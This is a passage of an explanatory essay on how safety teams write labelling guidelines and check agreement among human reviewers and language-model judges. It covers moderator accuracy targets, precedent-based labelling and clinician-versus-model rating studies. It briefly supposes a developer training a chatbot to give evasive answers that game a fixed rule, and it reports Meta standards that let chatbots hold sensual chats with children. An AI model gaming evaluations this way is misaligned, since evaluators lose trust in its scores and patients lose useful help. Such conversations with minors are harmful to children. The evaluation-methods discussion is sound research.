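A program assigned these labels by matching each action to reference answers, so reviewer disagreement didn't affect them. Even so, Gemini's unsafe rate more than quadrupled, and Seed replaced Kimi in last place. The right-hand column isn't a fair measure of the agents, because they were working under the other protocol. When Gemini received the minimal protocol in its prompt, its unsafe rate was 15 percent. If the guideline had only banned "unauthorized actions", each reviewer would have had to choose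 a protocol on their own, and the scores would have shifted whenever the staff changed.

Someone who prefers judgement can reply that a fixed rule is also easier to game. A developer who knows the third version of the missed-dose guideline can train a chatbot to answer every question about doses with "it depends on the medicine". That answer always passes, although a reviewer with more freedom might object that it doesn't help a worried patient. Supporters of rules would keep some test items private and measure unhelpfulness separately, which solves part of the problem but adds more rules.

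### The case for keeping judgement

In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo, who later led the DICES project, and Chris Welty argued against seeking a single correct label for each item. They held that disagreement between reviewers is information about the item, and that adding instructions until everyone agrees discards it. Barbara Plank's *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022) examines how such disagreement affects data collection, model training and evaluation. On this view, a reply that divides ten reviewers evenly differs in an important way from one that all ten reject. If a rule makes every reviewer fail both replies, that difference is lost to the developer and to any classifier trained on the labels.

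However, a split vote is informative only if it has the right cause. Publishing the split vote on the missed-dose reply, for example, would preserve Ana's mistake along with Carol's objection. A developer must also eventually decide whether to release the model. If it keeps every vote and treats a reply as unsafe when 40 percent of reviewers object, that threshold is also a fixed rule, and it may get less scrutiny than a guideline about doses would.

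Another argument for judgement is that guideline writers can't eliminate it. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* used the language model GPT-4o to decide which of two responses better satisfied each of 21 principles, such as rejecting cruelty and being helpful. A reviewer has nothing to decide only when there is what the paper calls consensus, meaning that every principle that favours either response favours the same one. Otherwise, the principles conflict or none of them favours either response, and the reviewer has to use judgement. Making the principles more specific reduces conflict but leaves more pairs that no principle covers, and adding principles to cover those pairs tends to create new conflicts. In two public datasets of human preferences about safety, the principles conflicted on 15 to 20 percent of the pairs.

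The same experiment also provides evidence against free judgement. Even where the principles were in consensus, the human labels contradicted them in 28.9 percent of cases in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and in 14 to 20 percent in PKU-SafeRLHF, depending on whether the labels recorded safety, helpfulness or overall preference. The researchers call this arbitrary, which is too harsh. Anthropic had largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions, so they were not disobeying the 21 principles. GPT-4o also makes a judgement when it decides what counts as cruel. When the researchers tested it as a labeller, it contradicted the consensus less than 1 percent of the time because it was in effect being compared with itself.

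Still, a reader who assumed that the human labels followed such principles would often be wrong about what the labels had rewarded. The paper's remedy is to supervise discretion as courts do. A judge gives reasons, later judges build on them, and a higher court can correct the result. A crowdworker's label usually comes with no reasons and no way to appeal it, even though a model trained on it may repeat the judgement in millions of conversations.

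### Facebook's accuracy target

Social media companies have years of experience getting large numbers of hired reviewers to follow detailed rules. *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019) draws on accounts from a dozen current and former employees of a site in Phoenix, Arizona, run by the contractor Cognizant. Facebook had told its contractors to prioritize accuracy over every other measure, and it counted a decision as accurate if its own employees agreed with it. The target was 95 percent. Cognizant usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s, and was at about 92 when Newton wrote.

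Each moderator made around 1,500 decisions a week. Facebook chose 50 or 60 of them at random, a quality reviewer at Cognizant checked those, and Facebook's staff checked a portion of the quality reviewer's work. If a moderator removed the right post for the wrong reason, the decision counted as an error. One moderator, whom Newton calls Miguel, thought the resulting figure was "fake" because agreement with an auditor doesn't show that a decision was right. He pointed out that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the decision would count as correct.

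Samples of this size are also a poor basis for judging one person. In audits of 55 decisions, a moderator who is right 95 percent of the time would score below 95 percent about half the time, and one who is right 92 percent of the time would reach 95 percent in about one audit in six. According to Newton, moderators who scored below 95 percent risked losing their jobs.

That threat gave moderators good reason to contest every error. A successful appeal raised a moderator's score without changing the original decision, much as adjudication raises agreement between reviewers who have already disagreed. Two former quality reviewers said that moderators lobbied them despite a ban, and one described colleagues waiting by his car and threatening to beat him. Scores collected under these conditions partly measure how hard moderators argue for them.

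Fixed rules settle questions in advance only if reviewers have the current version, and some errors at Facebook came from the way it distributed its rules. Moderators worked from the public guidelines, a longer internal set and 15,000 words of answers to known questions. They also got almost daily guidance through a news feed, which didn't show posts in chronological order. Six employees told Newton they had made mistakes because an outdated post was at the top.

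When the system worked as intended, it made moderators enforce rules they disliked. The policy allowed a post calling for the sterilization of autistic people, because autism wasn't on the list of protected characteristics, but required moderators to remove the same demand about men. Miguel found the first post offensive but left it up. Any other moderator who knew the list would have done the same, so nobody would have lost a point for following an under-inclusive rule.

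SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019) gives a higher target, 98 percent, for Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida. Two errors in 55 audited decisions would miss that target. Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported that the site regularly missed it. Both outlets were summarizing a second investigation by Newton's employer, The Verge, so they aren't independent confirmation. Cognizant announced later that year that it would leave content moderation, and these targets are weak evidence of what companies demand of reviewers now.

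### Detailed examples of a bad rule

In August 2025, Reuters described an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which told staff and contractors what to accept when building and training the company's chatbots. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the story, the document was more than 200 pages long. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

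The document set thresholds and put acceptable examples next to unacceptable ones, two methods that make a guideline easy to apply. In violent images, for instance, chatbots could show somebody punching or kicking an elderly person, but not death or gore. The document used the same methods to permit romantic or sensual conversations with children, and drew the line at describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

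The case shows that precise examples and senior approval do not prevent a company from adopting an indefensible rule. It doesn't prove that examples can make reviewers apply a bad rule consistently, because the story contains no reviewers' labels or agreement figures, and Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, acknowledged that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently. Reviewers who followed these examples would probably still have agreed with each other, judging by how much detailed instructions raised agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment.

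Stone also said the examples were mistaken and contradicted Meta's policies, which prohibited such conversations. If so, contractors had policies that banned these conversations and examples that allowed them. Parmar and colleagues found that crowdworkers tend to copy patterns in the examples they are given, so the examples may well have influenced contractors more than the ban did.

Even here, writing the rule down had a benefit, because somebody could show it to a reporter. Meta removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. If the guideline had only told contractors to keep conversations with children "appropriate", the same leniency could have become normal practice with no document for anyone to object to. Willison (2025) found the contents grim but considered documents like this some of the best evidence of how these systems can be expected to behave, and wanted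 AI companies to be more open about them. Detailed rules can serve a strict policy equally well. Fox News' *Leaked Meta documents show how AI chatbots handle child exploitation* describes another set of Meta guidelines, which spell out for contractors what chatbots must refuse on that subject.

Neither Facebook's target nor Meta's standards show how common such problems are. Newton's sources came from a site with about 1,000 of the 15,000 people who reviewed content for Facebook, and a company spokeswoman said their stories didn't reflect most contractors' daily experience. Reuters chose the most troubling passages from 200 pages, so readers can't tell what share of that document was bad. To estimate how often companies write bad rules, researchers would need outside experts to judge a random sample of rules from many companies.

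### Flags, escalation and written reasons

A team can also have reviewers apply the rule and report where it fits badly, most simply by adding an "ambiguous" flag to the ordinary labels. Tang and colleagues used one when they measured how well people agreed on the phone agents' actions. Two product-operations professionals labelled each action as safe, unsafe or a failure to act, and flagged any they were unsure about. They didn't know which agent had acted, how the program had scored the action or what the other person had chosen. The researchers calculated agreement from these first labels, before a third expert adjudicated.

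| Sample | Actions | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 158 | 86.1% | 0.781 | 0.685 to 0.866 |
| Borderline | 40 | 85.0% | 0.748 | 0.570 to 0.910 |

The two experts disagreed on 22 of the representative actions and 6 of the 40 borderline ones. Surprisingly, the borderline actions were hardly any harder, but the sample is small. True agreement on them could plausibly be anywhere from 13 points lower than on the representative ones to 11 points higher. A default for doubtful cases may also have helped the experts agree. They labelled an incomplete, malformed or misdirected action a failure to act unless it amounted to unsafe behaviour.

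Tang and colleagues do not report how many actions the experts flagged, or whether those were the ones they disagreed about. A team that uses flags needs to know both. If reviewers mostly flag items that other people would label differently, the team can use one reviewer's flags to decide which items need a second opinion. If flags and disagreements are unrelated, reviewers don't know when their own reading is unusual. Ana, for example, would not have flagged the missed-dose reply, because she didn't know she was judging the wrong text.

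Flagging a case as ambiguous works best when the reviewer must still choose a label. A reviewer who picks *IndicSafe*'s "ambiguous" label gives no verdict, so reviewers under pressure to match colleagues can use it to avoid disagreeing. Tang and colleagues' experts gave both a label and a flag, which let the researchers calculate agreement on every item.

Flagged items then have to go to someone with the authority to decide, and the Phoenix site shows how this can fail. Moderators could ask a more experienced colleague for help, but this took time, and managers were watching their output. Every moderator Newton asked said that Cognizant discouraged staff from taking questions to Facebook. Supervisors made up policy instead. When the rules didn't address images of erotic choking, a team leader decided to allow them unless the fingers pressed into the skin. The test was precise, but the team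 leader had no authority to set Facebook's policy, and other sites could have been using a different test.

Escalation can take a lot of specialists' time, even at a company willing to support it. If 20 reviewers each label 400 items a day and escalate 5 percent of them, specialists receive 400 questions a day. At five minutes each, the answers take 33 hours, which is a full day's work for at least four people. The specialists can keep up only if they add their answers to the guideline, so that reviewers stop asking the same questions.

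Written reasons help because the next reviewer can't tell from a verdict alone which feature of the reply decided it. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* calls for datasets that record the reasons for discretionary decisions. Writing a paragraph for every label would be too slow at 400 items a day, but a team could reasonably require a sentence for each flagged item.

### Deciding by precedent

A reviewer can keep a record with less effort by listing the earlier decisions they relied on. Chen and Zhang (2023) turned this into a procedure in *Case Law Grounding*. Software first finds the past cases whose text most resembles the new one. The reviewer then marks each as a precedent or as importantly different, and the verdict follows from the decisions in the precedents. Reviewers do not have to explain why a case applies, but anyone who questions the verdict can see which cases it was based on.

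Chen and Zhang tested the procedure with 35 members of three Reddit communities and 60 crowdworkers from two groups with different experience of toxic content. The Reddit members decided whether to keep or remove comments, and the crowdworkers rated social media posts for toxicity. Some participants worked from written rules and others from 15 similar past cases. In four of the five groups, verdicts based on past cases matched the group's recorded decisions more often than verdicts based on rules, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points. In the fifth, a Reddit community where people ask whether they behaved badly, the gain was only 3.3 points and not statistically significant.

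The participants who saw past cases also gave their own verdicts, which did not have to follow the precedents. In the four communities that had improved, these free verdicts were not significantly better than those of people using written rules. The improvement apparently came from holding reviewers to the examples they had chosen, not just from showing them relevant ones. In the fifth community the pattern reversed, and free verdicts beat the written rules by 20 points. Chen and Zhang suspect this was because its moderators tolerated ambiguous posts, but they did not test that explanation.

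The experiment measured how well verdicts matched a community's earlier decisions. It did not measure agreement between reviewers or whether the earlier decisions were wise, so a community that had always tolerated a certain insult would have scored well by continuing to tolerate it. The written rules were the communities' existing guidelines, so the result doesn't show that precedents would work better than a guideline as narrow as the one in Röttger and colleagues' experiment.

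Precedents would be most useful to a safety team where the rules don't cover a case. For example, the third version of the missed-dose guideline doesn't cover a reply that tells a user to stop taking a medicine altogether. A pharmacist who reviews the first such reply might rule that telling someone to stop their blood pressure tablets is unsafe. A reviewer who later sees the same advice about hay fever tablets can follow that ruling or mark the new case as different. In Kaplow's terms, the pharmacist gives a standard its content after the event, but reviewers of later replies have that content in advance. Reviewers will also follow mistaken rulings, so someone needs the power to overturn them and the time to relabel every reply that depended on them.

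### What happens when hard items disappear

Teams sometimes remove ambiguous items. If reviewers disagreed about the removed items, this always looks like progress because the agreement rate rises. Suppose two reviewers label 200 replies, 40 of them borderline, and their disagreements split evenly in each direction.

| | All 200 replies | The 160 clear replies | The 40 borderline replies |
|---|---|---|---|
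| Both say safe | 142 | 130 | 12 |
| Both say unsafe | 36 | 26 | 10 |
| Reviewers disagree | 22 | 4 | 18 |
| Percentage agreement | 89% | 97.5% | 55% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Average share labelled unsafe | 23.5% | 17.5% | 47.5% |

If the team drops the borderline replies, kappa rises from 0.69 to 0.91, which meets most targets. But the guideline and the labels stay the same, so reviewers will still disagree about the next borderline reply. The chatbot also appears safer, because its unsafe rate falls from 23.5 to 17.5 percent. *BabelSafe*'s filter raises agreement in much the same way, by dropping items on which too few of its model labellers agree.

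Publishing all three columns would avoid the problem. The team could also report the unsafe rate as a range, from 14 percent if every borderline reply counts as safe to 34 percent if every one counts as unsafe. A reader comparing two chatbots would then know that a gap of a few points might depend entirely on how the developer treats borderline replies.

Reporting borderline cases separately can also show that "borderline" was a poor description. If Tang and colleagues had left out their 40 borderline actions, agreement would have risen only from 85.9 to 86.1 percent. Most of the experts' disagreements were about actions from the representative sample, so a team looking only at the borderline actions would have missed them.

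Some items are unusable and have to be removed. Tang and colleagues excluded 16 of their 700 cases from the main analysis because the program couldn't score them. For a stricter version, they removed another 32 in which the safe and unsafe places to tap were too close together to tell apart. They published the results for all three sets. The agents' safety ranking stayed the same, and no agent's rate of safe actions changed by more than 3.1 points. These exclusions depended only on features of the test cases, so they couldn't favour items on which the experts agreed. A safety team can do the same by deciding what makes an item unusable before anybody labels it.

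## Language models as reviewers under the same guidelines

A team can also give its guideline to a language model, usually because a model can label thousands of replies in the time a clinician needs for a few. A model can also help find sentences in the guideline that need rewriting, because it took no part in the team's discussions and its labels depend only on the written guideline and its training. Researchers have tested both uses by running models on fixed sets of items. These tests are easy to repeat, but most of them show only how models apply a guideline, not how people would.

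### Finding unclear wording

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a process for improving a policy. Experts write the policy and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 labels the same examples from the policy, without seeing the experts' labels. The experts then study the mismatches, ask the model to explain its labels, and rewrite the unclear parts of the policy. They repeat this until they are satisfied. OpenAI claimed that this cuts the time needed to develop a policy from months to hours.

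The loop resembles Ana and Ben's pilot round, except that a model can relabel the same replies after every rewrite with no memory of the previous round. The guideline's owners do remember those replies and may write rules that fit few others, so they still need to test the final version on new replies.

Suppose the owners have a model label replies under the third version of the missed-dose rule. One reply reads "Some people take two, and most are fine." A pharmacist labels it safe because the rule exempts reports of what other people do. The model labels it unsafe because "most are fine" implies that a double dose is acceptable. Both labels follow from the text, so the owners have found a conflict between the rule and its exemption, which they can resolve by adding one sentence.

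Mismatches can also arise even when the wording is clear, because the model misapplied a sentence or the expert chose the wrong label. The model's explanation can help locate the cause, but Oesterling and colleagues warn that it may not reflect how the model reached its label. A sensible safeguard is to rewrite a sentence only if an expert agrees that it allows both readings. Otherwise, corrections for one model's quirks gradually build up in the guideline.

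### Writing a policy for a model

OpenAI has since released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model anyone can download that labels text according to a policy the user supplies. Its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends dividing a policy into instructions, definitions, criteria for violating and acceptable content, and short examples from both sides of the boundary. It tells writers to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", to state which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and to send ambiguous cases to a person. It also suggests running a new policy through the model before adopting it, to find definitions that are too broad.

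Most of this advice would also suit a human team, but the advice on length is more specific to models. The model can handle a policy of about 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), but OpenAI reports that early testing favoured 400 to 600 tokens, or very roughly 300 to 450 English words. OpenAI also found that adding more policies to the same prompt reduced accuracy slightly. A team checking for dozens of kinds of harm could therefore run the model once per policy, which would be impractical for human reviewers because they would have to reread every reply dozens of times.

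*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* automated even the rewriting. The task was to mark the names of diseases, chemicals and other biomedical entities in research abstracts. A model marked ten abstracts using the original human guideline, and a program compared its marks with gold labels and selected the most frequent kind of mismatch. The model then explained the pattern, turned the explanation into a general rule with an exception, and added it to the guideline. The cycle continued until a revision brought no improvement, and that revision was discarded.

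They tested the refined guidelines on 100 other abstracts from each of three datasets, using models from the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families. They scored the models by F1, which is lowered by both missed and spurious marks and is 1 for a perfect match. On the disease dataset, GPT-5 scored 0.46 with a short prompt, 0.73 with the original guideline and 0.76 with the refined one. Across datasets and models, refinement typically added only 0.01 to 0.03. The gains were statistically significant on every dataset for Gemini and on none for DeepSeek, with mixed results for GPT-5.

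One refinement shows why the overall gain was small. GPT-5 had missed seven disease terms in the ten practice abstracts, many of them in lists of a patient's symptoms. A new rule about such lists reduced the misses to one, but the model also began marking some terms it should have left alone. Ten abstracts are also too few to contain every common mistake. However, the final cycle on one dataset cost only about two dollars with GPT-5 and 25 cents with Gemini, so a team could easily afford a larger practice set.

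### Would the same wording help people?

The biomedical study gives good evidence that wording written for people can also work for models, because the original guideline for human annotators produced most of the improvement. It doesn't show that wording that works for models also works for people, because the researchers asked for rules that would suit both but tested the results only on models. One new rule is headed "Annotate coordinated headless phenotype/pathology complements as DiseaseClass". A model can apply that sentence to thousands of abstracts, but a doctor who has never studied grammar may need to read it several times and might do better with two examples.

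Some guideline changes should help both people and models. For example, stating whether hedged permission counts as permission would keep both from having to guess. Röttger and colleagues' experiment showed how much detailed criteria can raise agreement among people. But people also forget rules, skim long documents and bring their own values to the task, so a revision that adds 20 exceptions could raise a model's score and lower people's scores.

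Agreement between a model and the experts can also hide an ambiguity. Suppose the model and the experts all take "harmful" to mean harmful to the typical patient. The loop finds no mismatch, so the owners don't clarify the word. When Carol joins the team, she takes it to mean harmful to the most vulnerable patient and labels dozens of replies differently. A model can therefore help find unclear sentences, but the absence of a mismatch is weak evidence that people will understand a sentence.

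The direct test would randomly assign human reviewers to the old wording or the model-refined wording and have both groups label fresh items without discussion. The team should also time both groups. If the new wording raises agreement by two points but doubles the time per reply, it may be worth using only in the model's prompt.

### How closely model judges matched clinicians

The best comparison between models and trained human reviewers comes from VERA-MH, the benchmark for how chatbots handle suicide risk. Bentley and colleagues had four models and six clinicians rate the same 90 conversations, using the same item text and instructions. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and their consensus was the rating that at least two of them chose.

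| Judge | Alpha with clinicians' consensus | Alpha across five runs of the same judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 0.92 |

Alpha among the clinicians was 0.77. The models may appear to have matched or beaten them partly because the models were compared with a consensus, which is easier to agree with than an individual. Voting removes some individual mistakes. Suppose every reviewer independently mislabels one item in ten, and there are only two labels. Two reviewers will agree on 82 percent of items, but a fourth reviewer will match the majority of the other three on about 88 percent, without being any more accurate than they are.

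The comparison with individual clinicians is fairer, and GPT-4o disagreed with them about as often as they disagreed with each other. It differed from a clinician in 232 of 1,350 pairs of ratings, while clinicians differed from each other in 229. Adding GPT-4o to the panel as an extra rater gave an alpha of 0.76, almost the same as before.

When the clinicians' consensus was "High Potential for Harm", the judges gave the same rating 77.4 to 84.9 percent of the time. Those percentages would fit 106 such ratings, of which Sonnet 4.5 matched 82 and GPT-5.2 matched 90. Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha but the lowest sensitivity, so a team that chose a judge by overall agreement alone would pick the one most likely to miss dangerous conversations.

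A judge can miss some failures and still produce a reasonable total if its false alarms offset them. GPT-4o gave a milder rating in 61 of the pairs where a clinician rated the potential for harm as high, and a high rating in 53 where the clinician's was milder. Overall, 21.8 percent of GPT-4o's ratings were high, compared with 23.9 percent of the clinicians'. GPT-4o may be accurate enough for an overall score, but not for deciding which conversations a specialist should read.

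The balance also varied by topic. GPT-4o was more often too strict than too lenient in rating whether the chatbot guided the user to human help, and more often too lenient in rating whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Its agreement with the consensus was 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o as the chatbot and 0.71 on those with Gemini 3. Bias towards its own model is one possible reason, but the clinicians also agreed with each other most on GPT-4o's conversations, so these may have been easier to rate. Bentley and colleagues sensibly advise against using a model as the only judge of itself, and suggest pooling several judges.

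### Why repeating a judgement doesn't make it right

All four judges were far more consistent with themselves than with the clinicians. In Krippendorff's terms, the figures of 0.92 to 0.98 measure stability, not accuracy. A judge that always accepts "your local crisis line" as a specific crisis service will make the same mistake in every run. Its alpha with itself would be 1, and taking the majority of five runs would not correct the mistake.

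Poor self-consistency is still a warning, so repeated runs can expose an unreliable judge, but they can't certify an accurate one.

Agreement between different models is better evidence, though models can share mistakes too. The four VERA-MH judges had a joint alpha of 0.78, and the closest pair, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.87, which is higher than either model's agreement with the clinicians. If the two had departed from the clinicians' consensus independently, they should have agreed with each other less than with the clinicians. They probably shared some readings that the clinicians did not, although the margins of error overlap. Someone would have to read the conversations where the two models differed from the clinicians to decide which of them had applied the rubric correctly.

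*BabelSafe* treats a label as gold when at least four of its five model labellers agree on it. To check these labels, the researchers sampled 80 items in each of 13 language settings and had ten people label each one. The human labels matched the gold labels 81.6 percent of the time on average. If half the items were unsafe, that would be a kappa of about 0.63.

This figure comes only from items that the models had found clear, so agreement would probably have been lower on those the filter removed. The models were not necessarily wrong when people disagreed with them, because the labellers were speakers of the language recruited from an online platform, not specialists in the regulations behind the rules. But a developer who assumes people would agree with these gold labels will be wrong on a sizeable share of items.

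### Models that disagree over the same rules

Without a detailed guideline, models fall back on their own defaults. Oesterling and colleagues compared five model judges on the drugs and weapons items in BeaverTails, a dataset of safe and unsafe responses that came without detailed labelling instructions. Each pair of judges disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of the items, even when both came from the same model family. The researchers infer that new human annotators could change 3,000 to 6,000 of the dataset's labels. This estimate is loose because it extends results from models to people and from drugs and weapons to all the other subjects.

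A long written specification doesn't guarantee better agreement. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025) gave three models OpenAI's complete model spec, the document that sets out how its chatbots should behave, and had them judge whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5 to 76.8 percent of the responses, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. Agreement was lower than on BeaverTails because the cases were unusually hard, not because the spec was detailed. The researchers designed the test prompts to force a choice between two worthwhile values, such as completing a task and giving honest business advice.

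Differences in strictness explain only part of the disagreement. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent of the responses and o3 flagged 35.5 percent. Their rate of agreement implies that Claude alone flagged about 23 percent and o3 alone about 10 percent. If Claude had merely applied the same standard more strictly, o3 alone would have flagged almost none.

One of the disputed responses was a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. The o3 model rated it compliant because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet counted the omissions as a breach of the spec's factual accuracy requirement. Zhang and colleagues checked the disputes and attributed most of them to different interpretations rather than oversights. The remedy here would be to add a sentence to the spec on whether leaving out a fact at the user's request counts as inaccuracy.

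The judges' disagreement also made it hard to tell how often the spec had failed. The researchers looked for prompts on which the judges flagged the responses of all five OpenAI models tested, since a rule that none of the models follows may contradict another rule. Among the prompts where the models' behaviour varied most, 9.7 percent met this test when two judges had to flag a response, and 49.4 percent did when one was enough. Reports of such a rate need to state how many judges had to agree.

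He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tried to reduce such disagreement. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude and asked five models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. At least one model dissented on more than half of the conversations for 20 of the rules. That share was over 85 percent for a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

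Their measure of disagreement is entropy:

D = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of judges who chose label k. With five judges and two labels, D is 0 when all agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

The first remedy was to instruct every judge how to read each rule, without changing the rule itself. He and colleagues adapted 12 ways of reading from the principles that courts use to interpret statutes. A narrow reading of "harm" might cover only physical injury, for example, while a broad one would include damage to somebody's feelings or reputation. On the five most disputed rules, judges without such an instruction had the highest or nearly the highest entropy. But no single way of reading worked for every rule. Many helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, while only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

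For the second remedy, one model rewrote five disputed rules and another scored each rewrite by playing 12 interpreters, each with a different way of reading. The rewrites greatly reduced disagreement, measured as entropy, even on 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting. Entropy for a rule about minimizing threats to humanity fell from 0.413 to 0.033. A value of 0.413 is what would result if one interpreter disagreed with the other 11 on every conversation. However, the interpreters were all prompts to one model rather than independent reviewers, so the low figures may not hold for a different model or for people.

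Some of the improvement probably came from making the rules easier to satisfy. One rule changed from "Your response must respect everyone's privacy" to "must not infringe upon anyone's privacy", and the rest of its list changed to match. A soup recipe clearly doesn't infringe upon anyone's privacy, but interpreters could argue about whether it "respects" privacy. The new wording settles thousands of irrelevant cases like this but doesn't help much with difficult ones, such as a request to identify a stranger in a photograph.

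He and colleagues had seven people check whether the rewrites changed the rules' meaning, and kept versions that most of them thought had not changed it substantially. They acknowledge that small edits can matter. One wording of a rule on torture requires a response to oppose torture, and another only forbids endorsing it, so a neutral history of torture might fail the first and pass the second. They also note that consistent judgements may not be the ones the rule's writer intended. Newer models have replaced most of the judges in these studies and may make fewer mistakes, but better reading can't settle questions that the rule's writers never decided.

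### When more than one label is defensible

When the owners leave a question open, or an item lacks the information to settle it, comparing a judge with one gold label per item can reward the wrong judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking human reviewers for every label they consider reasonable (a response set) instead of forcing them to choose one.

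Suppose reviewers have labelled 100 replies. They agree that 60 are safe and 20 are unsafe. On each of the other 20, 10 percent of reviewers accept only "unsafe", 30 percent accept only "safe", and 60 percent accept either. When the form allows only one label, most reviewers who accept either choose "safe", so the majority vote makes "safe" the gold label for all 20.

Model judge X labels the 80 clear replies correctly and calls the 20 doubtful ones unsafe. Model judge Y calls the doubtful ones safe but misses half of the clear failures.

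| Test | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the single gold label | 80% | 90% |
| Gives a label that most reviewers accept | 100% | 90% |
| Matches a rule that a reply is unsafe if at least half of reviewers accept "unsafe" | 100% | 70% |

The usual test selects Judge Y, even though Judge Y passed ten replies that every reviewer considered unsafe. Judge X never gave a label that most reviewers would reject. It lost 20 points only because its labels on the doubtful cases differed from those of reviewers who could have chosen either label.

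The third test reflects what a developer might do with the labels. Guerdan and colleagues treat the cut-off as a policy decision. At 50 percent, the doubtful replies count as unsafe, because 70 percent of reviewers accept that label. If the owners raised the cut-off to 80 percent, the same replies would count as safe and Judge Y would lead again, by 90 percent to 80. With response sets, the owners still have to decide how cautious to be, but that decision is kept separate from how reviewers tend to answer when a form makes them choose one label.

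When the researchers compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the judge chosen with the usual method performed 34 percent worse than the one chosen with their own. This result comes from one task and one dataset, so it shows that the choice of method can make a large difference, but not how much it typically matters.

Most existing datasets contain only forced choices. A team can estimate the response sets behind them if it knows how often people who accept both labels choose each one. Guerdan and colleagues assume in their model that this tendency is the same for every reviewer. That assumption would be false for a team that included both Ben, who chooses the lenient option when he is unsure, and somebody who chooses the strict one. Asking for response sets directly is safer, at least on the sample used to choose a judge. With only two labels, a team can get the same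 information by adding "maybe" and telling reviewers to choose it whenever they find both "safe" and "unsafe" reasonable.
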